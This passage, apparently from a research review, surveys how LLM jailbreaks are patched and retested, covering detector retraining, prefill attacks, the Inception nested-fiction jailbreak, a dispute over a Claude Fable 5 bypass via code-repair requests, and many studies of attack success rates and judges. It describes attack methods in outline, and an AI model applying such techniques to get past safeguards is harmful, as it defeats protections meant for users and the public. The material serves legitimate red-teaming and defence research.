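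The developer starts with one observed attack, uses a language model to generate many similar ones, and then uses these to adjust a defence. Peng and colleagues, who call the generation step jailbreak proliferation, compared five defences built this way. The best was an input classifier retrained on the generated attacks. With one observed example of each attack strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds, and more than 15 on attacks that differed more from the examples.

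For an attack that originally succeeded on 60% of requests, those factors would mean success rates below 0.25% and below 4%. The first is close to a complete fix for that strategy. With the second, a patient attacker could still succeed, since 100 independent tries at 4% would almost certainly include at least one success.

These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave on speed. They also strengthen the case for sending developers a working example even when the paper will leave it out, because a general description gives the language model less to copy. But they don't show that Google is wrong about lasting fixes. A classifier trained on variants of one strategy won't necessarily recognise a different strategy that exploits the same weakness, and someone has to find and report that second strategy before the process can begin again.

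### Detectors that retrain every week

Piet and colleagues studied how well a jailbreak detector works as attackers change their methods. Their data set, JailbreaksOverTime, contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks come from archived copies of Jailbreak Chat, where users voted for or against each attack. For each day, the team sampled jailbreaks in proportion to their net votes. The harmless requests come from real conversations with chatbots.

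Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. The rate rose because users had moved on to newer jailbreaks, not because anyone had tried to defeat this detector.

They then let a detector retrain itself every week. It labelled the new messages and added them to its training data as if the labels were correct. People supplied labels only for the first month. Weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with the threshold set so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. This worked as well as retraining each week on labels that people had checked.

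A detector can improve by learning from its own guesses because handwritten jailbreaks change gradually. A new version usually looks enough like an old one for the detector to label it correctly, and after retraining on that label, the detector can recognise the next version too. If an attack looks entirely new, the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label.

To find those attacks, the team built a second system called Active Monitoring. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the original request, attaches it to several requests known to be harmful, and sends them to a language model. If the model answers them, the jailbreak is real and probably works widely. The system needs no training, and it caught some attacks that the weekly detector missed, including automatically generated suffixes. However, at a 1% false alarm rate, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with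 0.2% for the weekly detector. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, because it raises too many false alarms for its labels to train another detector safely.

Whether a detector flags 0.1% or 1% of harmless messages matters a lot to users. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks, and the detector catches nearly every jailbreak. It would also block about 1,000 harmless messages a day at the 0.1% rate and about 10,000 at the 1% rate, or ten for every jailbreak.

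The study probably makes the defender's job look easier than it is. It assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or try to get around it, and it leaves out attacks spread over several messages. The data also end in 2023, before many of the attacks that companies now face. Even so, weekly retraining is clearly practical, and it makes published results go out of date sooner. If a company retrains its detector weekly, an attack success rate measured one week may be wrong the next, even without a new model, an announcement or a report from a researcher.

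### Removing an interface feature

Some companies let software developers write the opening words of the model's reply, often to keep the answer in a fixed format. An attacker can use the same feature to start the reply with agreement. The 2023 suffix search needed many rounds of computation to make such an opening likely, but with this feature the attacker can just type it.

Anthropic knew about the problem by May 2025. Its safety report for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which Willison quotes, describes these attacks as "sometimes effective". The attacks worked through the developer interface but not on the chat website, which lacks the feature they use.

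The fix is to reject any request that ends with a message written in the model's voice. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, reports that OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock service and, for Claude 4.6, Anthropic already do this. But Do found that both open-weight and closed models remained vulnerable when customers reached them through providers that still accept such requests.

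Removing a feature from an interface stops every attack there that depends on it, whatever the wording, so a test can't get around the fix by adapting the attack. The check that blocks the feature can be added in a day, but it will break the programs of honest customers who rely on the feature, so a company may prefer to wait until it releases a new model. Nobody can remove the feature from an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model controls all the text that goes in.

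Do's result also matters for retesting. If one company closes the feature and another still sells access to the same model with the feature open, two researchers can get opposite results from identical weights. If a paper names the snapshot but not the provider, readers can't work out why the results differ.

### The Inception jailbreak

Outsiders often can't tell which kind of fix a company chose, or whether it made one. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes the Inception jailbreak, which David Kuzsmar reported. The attacker asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second one inside it where the usual limits don't seem to apply. Almost identical wording worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. In a second jailbreak, which Jacob Liddle reported, the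 attacker asks the model how it should not answer, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. This worked on all of the same services except Meta AI.

CERT published its note on 25 April 2025, having told the companies at different times.

| Company | Date notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
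| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

Microsoft, which owns Copilot, has no entry in the list of companies.

DeepSeek accepted that the example was a jailbreak but denied that it revealed a flaw in the system's architecture. The example apparently included what looked like the model's internal parameters and standing instructions. DeepSeek said the model had made these up and promised to keep improving its protections. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, even though its main text names DeepSeek among the affected services. The company seems to have meant that it didn't consider a jailbreak a vulnerability.

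The note also contradicts itself about fixes. It says that various affected companies provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it prints only DeepSeek's statement and lists the status of the other six as unknown. Some companies may have replied privately. But the note doesn't name any company that made a change, or say what was changed or when, so a researcher couldn't use it to explain why a later test failed.

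CERT considered the two jailbreaks low in severity on their own but more worrying because they worked on so many systems. A company looking only at its own product might therefore have given them low priority.

The case came up again in late 2026. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) summarizes, in Greek, a complaint by a researcher, presumably Kuzsmar, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to the summary, the researcher had described seven jailbreaks in July with colleagues from CERT. Two worked on Claude, and the researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market debut, the researcher tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude. The researcher also says Anthropic did not answer further reports.

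This was a replay test, and the attack still worked. The researcher argues that even the most basic block list would have stopped those prompts, which is true if the wording was identical. Anthropic may have closed the report without changing anything, or it may have fixed one model or interface and lost the fix when it released another, which could easily happen if the fix was in a model's training. The evidence for any of this is thin. It comes from one person's account, and without the number of tries, we can tell only that the prompts can work, not how often they do.

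Inception may not be unusual. Futurism reported that a team at Ben-Gurion University found that a jailbreak more than seven months old still worked on many leading models. Researchers could be wrong to assume either that a reported attack has stopped working by publication or that it still works, and testing it again takes little effort.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a dispute over a single jailbreak led the US government to order the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Willison, who was running a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm. The shutdown stopped every possible variant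 of the jailbreak in less than five hours, but only by withdrawing the whole product.

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks says officials warned the company and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The government feared that the models' advanced hacking abilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them". The article also mentions reports that a Chinese group had gained access to the model.

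In the statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic replied that the jailbreak wasn't serious. It said that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

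Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gave a fuller account of the test after Anthropic shared the government's report with her. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her. The testers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when they asked for that instead. The testers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

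Moussouris thinks the model was working as intended. Defenders need to find a flaw, fix it and check that the fix works, and in her view a developer can't remove the model's ability to do this without making it worse at repairing software. Willison agrees and adds that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

The government could make a reasonable argument, although the published accounts don't spell it out. To show that a repair works, a test usually has to trigger the flaw in the old code but not in the new code. A script that triggers the flaw is at least the start of an attack on anyone who hasn't installed the repair. And if Anthropic considered security reviews risky enough to refuse, a user who gets much the same information by asking for a repair has bypassed its safeguard.

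Anthropic could have narrowed the gap by letting the model repair code but not write scripts that trigger the flaw. Defenders would then have had to check the repairs themselves, and a skilled attacker could still have compared the old code with the new to find the flaw. A classifier would also have had trouble, because a defender and an attacker can send the same code with the same request, and nothing in the text shows which of them owns the software. Checking who the customer is might work better than checking what they ask, but it would exclude many legitimate users who can't easily prove what they do, such as volunteers who maintain open-source projects.

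On the public evidence, Moussouris has the stronger case about this jailbreak. The flaws were known or planted, other models could find the known ones, and people had to do part of the work. Her wider claim will be harder to defend as models improve. If a later model could turn a request for a repair into a working attack on an important system without human help, the same wording would be much more dangerous, and some loss of defensive use might be worth accepting.

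Anthropic later restored access and opened its reporting program for cyber jailbreaks. The two sides never agreed on whether the testers had found a jailbreak, and that affects how to measure a fix. If repairing insecure code is legitimate help, requests for it count as harmless, and a patch that blocks them makes the model worse by overblocking. If it is forbidden help, every successful repair counts towards the attack success rate, and the same patch is a success. A researcher has to decide which rule applies before running the first test.

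## Tests of published attacks on later model versions

Since 2023, several teams have rerun published jailbreaks on later versions of the same models. The original inputs usually work less well on newer versions, while methods that generate new inputs lose much less of their effectiveness. Newer versions aren't always safer, and teams that tested the same pair of snapshots have disagreed about how much had changed.

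### Handwritten jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 in 2023

Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped those with similar wording. The small groups circulated for 42 days on average and the large ones for 208. The oldest large group, in which ChatGPT plays a character with no rules, appeared on 8 January 2023 and was still spreading in October. Many of these prompts probably kept working for months, because users pass on prompts that work, but they may also repost ones that have failed.

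The team combined five jailbreak prompts from each of the 11 largest groups with 390 forbidden requests. They sent each combination five times, which gave 107,250 replies, and used a language model to judge whether each reply answered the request. They compared three GPT-3.5 snapshots from 2023.

The prompts' average success rate was 68.5% on the March snapshot, 67.1% on the June snapshot and 10.3% on the November snapshot. The best single prompt's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 48%.

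In the control tests, which used no jailbreak, GPT-3.5 complied with about 41% of the requests on all three snapshots, largely because the set includes questions about politics, law and money that the model often answered. By November, adding an old jailbreak made the model less likely to comply than asking directly. This suggests that OpenAI did more than make the model better at recognising dangerous requests, since that alone should have lowered the rate for plain requests too.

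Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, inside the prompts that had stopped working. The November snapshot refused to answer those too, so they suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. These refusals are the best evidence of a deliberate patch in any of the studies described here. Shen and colleagues had reported their findings to OpenAI, but the company had not acknowledged the report when they submitted the paper. OpenAI could have found the prompts on its own, since they were public.

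The team got around the safeguard fairly easily by rewording the prompts with machine translation or a language model, or by adding random spelling mistakes. The average success rate rose to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best prompt reached 86%. It usually took fewer than ten rewordings to exceed the original prompt's success rate. Of 129 prompts from smaller groups, three still worked more than 80% of the time without changes, so a retest limited to the most popular prompts would have missed them.

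Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, tested 77 handwritten templates with 100 harmful questions on the March and June snapshots. On average, 51.55 templates (67%) worked for each question in March and 22.38 (29%) in June. The success rates of seven templates fell by more than 90 percentage points, while nine templates did better on the June snapshot, most of them only slightly. Every question got an answer with at least one template on both snapshots, so counting only the best result for each question would have shown no change.

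Yu and colleagues also got a template that had failed on the June snapshot to work again by adding text to the beginning. They point out that OpenAI's June release notes mention better refusals in general. The templates may therefore have become less effective because of broader training rather than a patch aimed at particular templates.

Shen and colleagues found almost no change from March to June, whereas Yu and colleagues found that the average success rate more than halved between the same two snapshots. The choice of requests probably explains much of this difference, because a model that answers a question about share prices without a jailbreak will keep answering it after a safety update. The teams also used different prompts and judges, so it's hard to say how much each factor mattered.

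### Old prompts compared with new ones

Takemoto (2024) compared old jailbreaks with an automated method on the same three snapshots in *All in How You Ask for It*. The method asks the target model to reword a forbidden request more mildly and then submits the new wording, with up to 25 attempts per request. For the old jailbreaks, Takemoto paired each of the 390 requests from Shen and colleagues with 24 handwritten prompts and counted a success if any of them worked. GPT-3.5 judged the responses.

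In the replay test, the success rate of the handwritten prompts fell from 77.2% of requests in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. The rewording method, used in the adapted test, showed no such decline and stayed above 80% throughout.

The November figure of 51.3% is much higher than the 10.3% that Shen and colleagues reported for the same snapshot, but the two measure different things. Takemoto gave the attacker 24 attempts at each request, while Shen and colleagues averaged over single attempts.

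Takemoto's 80% also overstates the effect of the rewording, because the November snapshot answered 34.4% of the requests when Takemoto asked up to 25 times without an attack. The 30 requests about illegal activity allow a cleaner comparison, since the model answered none of them without an attack. The handwritten prompts succeeded on 10% of these and the rewording method on 60%. Even the 60% may be too high, because repeated rewording can turn a request into a milder one, as Takemoto acknowledges.

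### The change on 16 February 2024

Snapshots come out months apart, so comparing them can't show when an attack stopped working for customers who use a model name that the developer points to newer versions over time. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* includes a test that ran every two weeks on names of this kind for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with GPT-4 judging whether the attacks succeeded.

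On 16 February 2024, the success rates of all but one of the attacks on GPT-3.5 began to fall. Most handwritten jailbreaks and most attacks that encode or translate the request largely stopped working. The automated methods GPTFuzz (by Yu and colleagues), PAIR and TAP were fairly stable. All three use language models to write new jailbreaks and improve them based on the target's replies. The study appears to have rerun these searches from scratch each time.

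According to the paper's footnotes, OpenAI moved the name gpt-3.5-turbo that day from the June 2023 snapshot to one dated 25 January 2024. The name gpt-4 pointed to its June 2023 snapshot for the whole period, and its results were much steadier, with small declines for only two attacks. The sudden fall on GPT-3.5 therefore came from a change of model, and a customer who had requested the June snapshot by its full name would probably not have seen it.

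In tests by Shen and colleagues, the November snapshot of GPT-3.5 already resisted most of the old handwritten prompts, but the model name for the default version never pointed to that snapshot. Developers who used that name stayed on the more vulnerable June snapshot for another 102 days. A November report that the old prompts had stopped working on GPT-3.5 could therefore have been true of the newest snapshot but not of the default one.

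*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023; later extended to more recent models) tested GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP on successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen, with GPT-4 as the judge. Under attack, the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 refused less often than the November 2023 version it replaced. The November version had also refused more often than the June one.

In other model families, too, resistance to attacks improved in some versions and declined in others. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 resisted GPTFuzz less well than the three earlier versions, while GPT-4o generally improved up to its November 2024 version. Among the open-weight models, newer versions of the smallest Qwen model refused more often, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 resisted attacks less well than its predecessors. Since these models are downloadable, the differences must come from how Qwen's developer,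 Alibaba, trained each version.

Liu and colleagues also attacked a small Qwen2 model before and after training it on about 20,000 safety examples, so they knew exactly what had changed.

| Measure | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, no attack | 31% | 81% |
| Refusals under GPTFuzz | 14% | 44% |
| Refusals under PAIR | 17% | 86% |
| Refusals under TAP | 16% | 91% |
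| Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews | 84% | 52% |

The training protected the model well against two of the three adapted attacks, but it reduced the model's accuracy on an unrelated review test to about the level of guessing. Something similar may have happened with GPT-3.5. The November snapshot, the most resistant to jailbreaks, scored 19% on the same kind of test, partly because it often didn't answer in the required format. The versions before and after it scored 87% and 74%. OpenAI may have relaxed some of the safety training to recover this ability, but it has not publicly confirmed this.

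### JailMeter's test of 11 attacks on 12 models

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison. The team wrote 60 forbidden requests, ten for each of six kinds of harm, and applied 11 published attack methods to each. The methods include handwritten role-plays, PAIR, requests disguised as computer code, and conversations that gradually become more harmful. The team sent the resulting 660 inputs and the 60 original requests to four Llama models and eight GPT models.

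Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. Huang and colleagues think this reflects better safety training. They describe the decline in words and give no average for its size, so the study doesn't establish a rate.

The design is close to a replay test, because the team used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o mini to make the inputs, then sent the same ones to all 12 models. An input tuned to GPT-4o mini may fail on a later model simply because the two models differ, just as many of the 2023 suffixes failed on models that nobody had patched. Rerunning each method on each target would probably have produced higher success rates on the newest models.

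However, one of their observations makes the decline more convincing. Attacks sometimes succeeded less often on small models than on large ones because the small models couldn't follow the complicated instructions and wrote something irrelevant. Newer models tend to follow instructions better, which should make these attacks more effective. If success rates fell anyway, improved safety probably outweighed the effect of better instruction following.

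### How the judge affects a retest

JailMeter is mainly a new judge. Jailbreaks often make the model surround its answer with role-play, warnings or code, and Huang and colleagues found that this extra text confuses other judges. Their system divides a reply into short passages and picks out those that bear on the original request. It then scores the selection:

quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

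Relevance and conciseness range from 0 to 1, and β sets the penalty for including unnecessary text. The system revises the selection until the score stops rising or it reaches a limit on rounds. It then checks whether the selected passages fully answer the request. This process takes about ten language model calls per reply, so the team trained a smaller model to imitate it and used that model to judge the 12 models.

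Researchers compared judges on 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, after removing obvious refusals. The accuracy figures imply that the human labellers counted 73 of these replies, or 22%, as successful attacks. The other judges gave very different totals for nearly the same replies.

| Judge | Share of replies it counted as successes |
|---|---|
| Human labellers | 22% |
| JailMeter, small version | 23% |
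| HarmBench | 34% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% |
| *Comprehensive Assessment* | 92% |

Researchers often reuse the judges from two test sets, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. If a researcher used one judge before a fix and the other after it, the reported attack success rate could fall from 92% to 8% even if the model hadn't changed.

The comparison favours JailMeter somewhat, because Huang and colleagues chose the definition of success that the labellers applied. They also ran most of the other judges on GPT-4o mini. The judge from *Comprehensive Assessment* originally used GPT-4, and in that form it agreed with human labels on 95% of 640 randomly chosen replies, though many of those were probably easy refusals.

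Changing the judge model can change the results even when the judging instructions stay the same. When Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT with GPT-5.1 as the judge, it missed every successful attack. Someone who upgraded the judge along with the target might therefore conclude that the developer had completely fixed the problem.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap on three open-weight models. Attacks that translate requests into less common languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when the judge looked for keywords, and 2.7% when a Qwen3 model judged the responses using StrongREJECT's instructions. The 2.7% figure may be too low, since StrongREJECT missed many successes in the JailMeter test, but the keyword figure is probably much less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks just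 by changing the number and arrangement of tries.

A strict judge could weaken the contrast between old and new inputs. Huang and colleagues found that several methods scored far below their published rates, typically those that restate, split up or repeatedly revise a request. The model often answered the revised request, but the answer no longer provided what the original had asked for. Takemoto's method also rewords requests, so its rate of over 80% may partly reflect the same problem, though Huang and colleagues didn't test it.

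### Retests on models from 2026

Published attacks still work on many recent models when researchers rerun them. In February 2026, Fang and colleagues reported that 20 of the 30 attacks they had rebuilt succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the ten models they tested. Thirteen succeeded at least 70% of the time on six or more models. A GPT-4o judge scored the attempts, and a stricter judge might produce lower rates, but it would have to reject a large share of the apparent successes for most of the attacks to look obsolete.

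Results also vary greatly between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. The testers combined attack techniques at random and with expert guidance. They found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, nor in the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but many in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's release date alone would have been a poor predictor of these results.

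Individual attacks can still succeed against a model with no universal jailbreak, and they can succeed more often against a newer version. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three Claude models on two families of attack used against all three. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judges voted that it was.

| Model | Success rate per attempt, both families | One persuasive message, no search |
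|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 3.00% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.72% | 0.42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 7.63% |

Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and the easiest to jailbreak. The persuasive message, which takes almost no effort, worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. All of these rates are low by 2023 standards, but they are rates per attempt. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts at a request would succeed 57% of the time on Fable 5.1 and 24% of the time on Fable 5.

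Benchmarks that change between editions are less useful for tracking progress. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies from text models by 19.8 percentage points in the earlier edition of the MLCommons benchmark and by 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the smaller increase as direct evidence of safer models, because MLCommons had changed the models, requests, attacks and judges.

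In their results, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the same requests without them, as GPT-3.5 did in November 2023. The developers may have trained these models to recognise known attacks, or the attacks may have confused them. Asking harmless questions inside the jailbreaks, as Shen and colleagues did, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

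### The retests side by side

The table separates replay tests from adapted tests. Because the studies' set-ups differed, the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Study | Attack | Versions, in order | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Shen and colleagues | 55 handwritten prompts, averaged | GPT-3.5: March, June, November 2023 | Language model | 68.5%, 67.1%, 10.3% |
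| Replay | Yu and colleagues | 77 handwritten templates, averaged | GPT-3.5: March, June 2023 | Trained classifier | 67%, 29% |
| Replay | Takemoto | Any of 24 handwritten prompts | GPT-3.5: March, June, November 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 77.2%, 66.1%, 51.3% |
| Replay | *Comprehensive Assessment* | Handwritten prompts | GPT-3.5: June 2023, January 2024 | GPT-4 | Sharp fall |
| Mostly replay | Huang and colleagues | 11 methods, 660 shared inputs | 12 Llama and GPT models | JailMeter, small version | Generally lower on newer models |
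| Adapted | Shen and colleagues | Reworded handwritten prompts | GPT-3.5: November 2023 | Language model | 27 to 39%, against 10.3% unchanged |
| Adapted | Takemoto | Automatic rewording | GPT-3.5: March, June, November 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Above 80% on all three |
| Adapted | *Comprehensive Assessment* | GPTFuzz, PAIR, TAP | GPT-3.5: June 2023, January 2024 | GPT-4 | Fairly stable |
| Adapted | Liu and colleagues | GPTFuzz, PAIR, TAP | GPT-3.5: June 2023, November 2023, January 2024 | GPT-4 | Lowest success in November |
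| Adapted | *A Red-Team Study* | Two attack families | Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | Panel of five | 5.76%, 2.72%, 8.19% |

Attack success rates fell in all the replay tests, although the size and timing of the decline varied. The adapted tests showed stable rates, temporary improvements and one clear deterioration. This is roughly what one would expect if developers often block familiar inputs but only sometimes fix the underlying weakness.

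Hardly any of the studies can show that a developer patched anything, because in most cases a patch, broader safety training or ordinary differences between models would produce the same numbers. Shen and colleagues come closest, because they found refusals of harmless questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that new safety systems may explain their results for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but the OpenAI announcement they cite was about custom chatbots, so it is weak evidence about the model.

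Much of the evidence also concerns OpenAI's models, which were convenient to study because the company kept several dated snapshots of the same model available at once. The large differences in the leaderboard suggest that OpenAI's record may not apply to other companies.

### Are attacks blocked within weeks?

OpenAI was slow to patch the handwritten jailbreaks of 2023. A prompt asking the model to play a character with no rules had been circulating for five months when OpenAI released its June snapshot, and prompts like it still worked on that snapshot. The November snapshot blocked most of them, ten months after the prompt began circulating. The default model name for developers didn't switch to a more resistant model until February 2024, after 13 months.

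Some attacks stopped working much sooner. The chatbot companies blocked the published 2023 suffixes within five days, and the success rates of some templates that Yu and colleagues tested fell sharply between two snapshots dated 15 weeks apart. Comparing snapshots can't date such changes more precisely than the gap between them. The test repeated every two weeks could have detected a quick patch, but the only sharp change it found came from the switch to a new model. Well-known jailbreaks kept working on GPT-4 at much the same rate throughout that test.

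Developers may now respond to attacks faster, because they can retrain detectors every week and build a defence from a single example of an attack. The 2026 studies can't show whether they do, because they compare different models rather than testing the same hosted system from one week to the next. None of the studies in the table measured the time between a researcher's report and the developer's fix.

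## When a blocked attack still shows a lasting weakness

An attack that a developer has blocked may still have exposed a vulnerability class that the block left in place. Four kinds of evidence would support that claim:

- **Variants:** new inputs made by the same method work after the fix.
- **Shared flaw:** the attack works on unrelated models from other developers.
- **Mechanism:** someone has explained why the attack works and checked a prediction that follows from the explanation.
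- **Cost:** finding another working input stays cheap.

Each of these tests can mislead on its own. Variants may survive only because the developer patched the attack hastily. Two models may share a flaw because one was trained on the other's replies, as Vicuna was on ChatGPT's. Researchers can easily invent a mechanism after the event, and a variant that one team can produce easily may be out of reach for another. An attack that passes all four tests is much harder to dismiss.

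### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why models trained to refuse still comply.

One lasting weakness is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. An attacker can write an input that makes these aims conflict. For example, the attacker may tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal almost never follows such a phrase.

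The conflict is built into the training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an earlier model whose method Wei and colleagues take as the basis for GPT-4's, to maximise roughly this quantity:

score = reward − β × (distance from the original model) + γ × (how well the model still predicts ordinary text)

The reward term in the training objective is high for replies that people prefer, including refusals. The other two terms, with weights β and γ, keep the model close to what it learned earlier. If the original model was very unlikely to refuse, refusing lowers the score even when people prefer it. A bigger model or more data doesn't remove this trade-off. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to include human values from the start of training instead of adding them at the end.

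The other reason is mismatched generalization, which means that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. A model may have learned to read a computer encoding or a rare language without being trained on any examples of refusing a request written in it.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 attacks, most of them based on these two ideas, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 requests drawn from the companies' own safety testing and labelled the replies by hand. On GPT-4, demanding an agreeable opening worked on seven requests (22%), while demanding a neutral greeting worked on two (6%). The difference supports the explanation, but the counts are small. The combined attacks gave a clearer result, with the best one working on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude. It did about as well on 317 other requests that the team had not seen while designing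 it.

The two explanations predict different things about patches. If objectives compete, teaching a model to refuse one kind of wording should still let attacks with other wording succeed. Claude v1.3 fits this well. Anthropic had announced it as "less susceptible to adversarial attacks", and there is evidence that the company had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack failed on it, including one that worked on 75% of the requests to GPT-4. Claude also refused a harmless question when it was placed inside the role-plays, much as GPT-3.5 did in November 2023. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded.

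If safety training does not cover everything a model can do, fixes should become less effective as models improve, because new abilities arrive without matching safety training. GPT-3.5 mostly could not follow the encoded requests, and the attack worked on 3% of them. GPT-4 could follow them and complied with 34%. An attack can therefore fail on an older model because that model cannot follow the request, and a researcher who then sees it work on the successor might wrongly suspect that the developer removed a patch.

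Disguised requests were still in use three years later. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers chose the jailbreaks for variety, so the count doesn't show how often ciphers succeed today, and ciphers may seldom work on the newest models. The June 2026 edition of *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that fixed disguises had almost stopped working on both models, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjust to the model's replies. Anthropic has apparently closed much of this gap, at least for simple disguises.

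A weakness of the theory is that its two explanations can fit nearly any jailbreak in hindsight. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that they could confirm these explanations only indirectly, since the companies don't publish the details of their models.

Cui, Ye and Hadfield-Menell's narrower explanation for attacks that imitate a model's reasoning is that models recognise a speaker by style. They tested this more directly by looking inside several models, and found that swapping the labels that mark who wrote each piece of text made almost no difference, according to *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*. Ye thinks the problem may be impossible to solve, but the experiments don't show that, because they tested how present models behave, not what a different training method could achieve.

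### A model trained against one attack

The Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the 2023 suffix attack, released R2D2, an open-weight model trained specifically to resist that attack. This made R2D2 a useful test of whether variants of a blocked attack still work. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion tried to break the model with a manually written template and, where that was not enough, an automated search for a suffix.

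| Attack on R2D2 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The suffix attack it was trained to resist | 6% |
| PAIR | 48% |
| TAP | 61% |
| The team's standard template, with suffix search | 12% |
| A template that includes an example of compliance | 90% |
| The same template, with suffix search | 100% |

The first three rates come from an earlier study that used different requests and a different judge, so small differences between them and the other rates mean little. But the gap between 6% and 100% is far too large for those changes in method to explain.

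R2D2 had learned to refuse inputs in which a request was followed by a suffix. The team's standard template had the same structure and worked poorly against it. When the team changed the structure, R2D2 no longer resisted the attack.

Whether the fix worked depends on how broadly one defines the class of attacks. The training blocked nearly all requests followed by a nonsense suffix, but it did little against the broader class of inputs that make refusal unlikely. An author who claims that a patched attack revealed a class should therefore define it before the retest, because one can always find some broader class that survives.

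The rest of the study shows how much an attack's success depends on fitting it to the target. The standard template alone worked on every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on none to GPT-4o. A version rewritten for GPT-4o worked on 72%, and adding a search brought this to 100%. The team concluded that testing with even a large set of fixed attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. But the results also weaken any claim about one universal flaw, since no single method worked well on all the models.

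### Attacks that carry over to other developers' models

Andriushchenko and colleagues also used their template with a suffix found on GPT-4 against Anthropic's models, making several attempts at each request.

| Model | Success rate of the attack built on GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% |

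OpenAI's and Anthropic's models evidently shared this weakness, although two of the six did not have it. A researcher who tested only Claude 2.0 and 2.1 would have reported that the fix worked, while one who also tested Claude 3 Sonnet would have reported that it failed. Evidence of a shared flaw is more convincing when the flaw appears in most of the models a team chose in advance.

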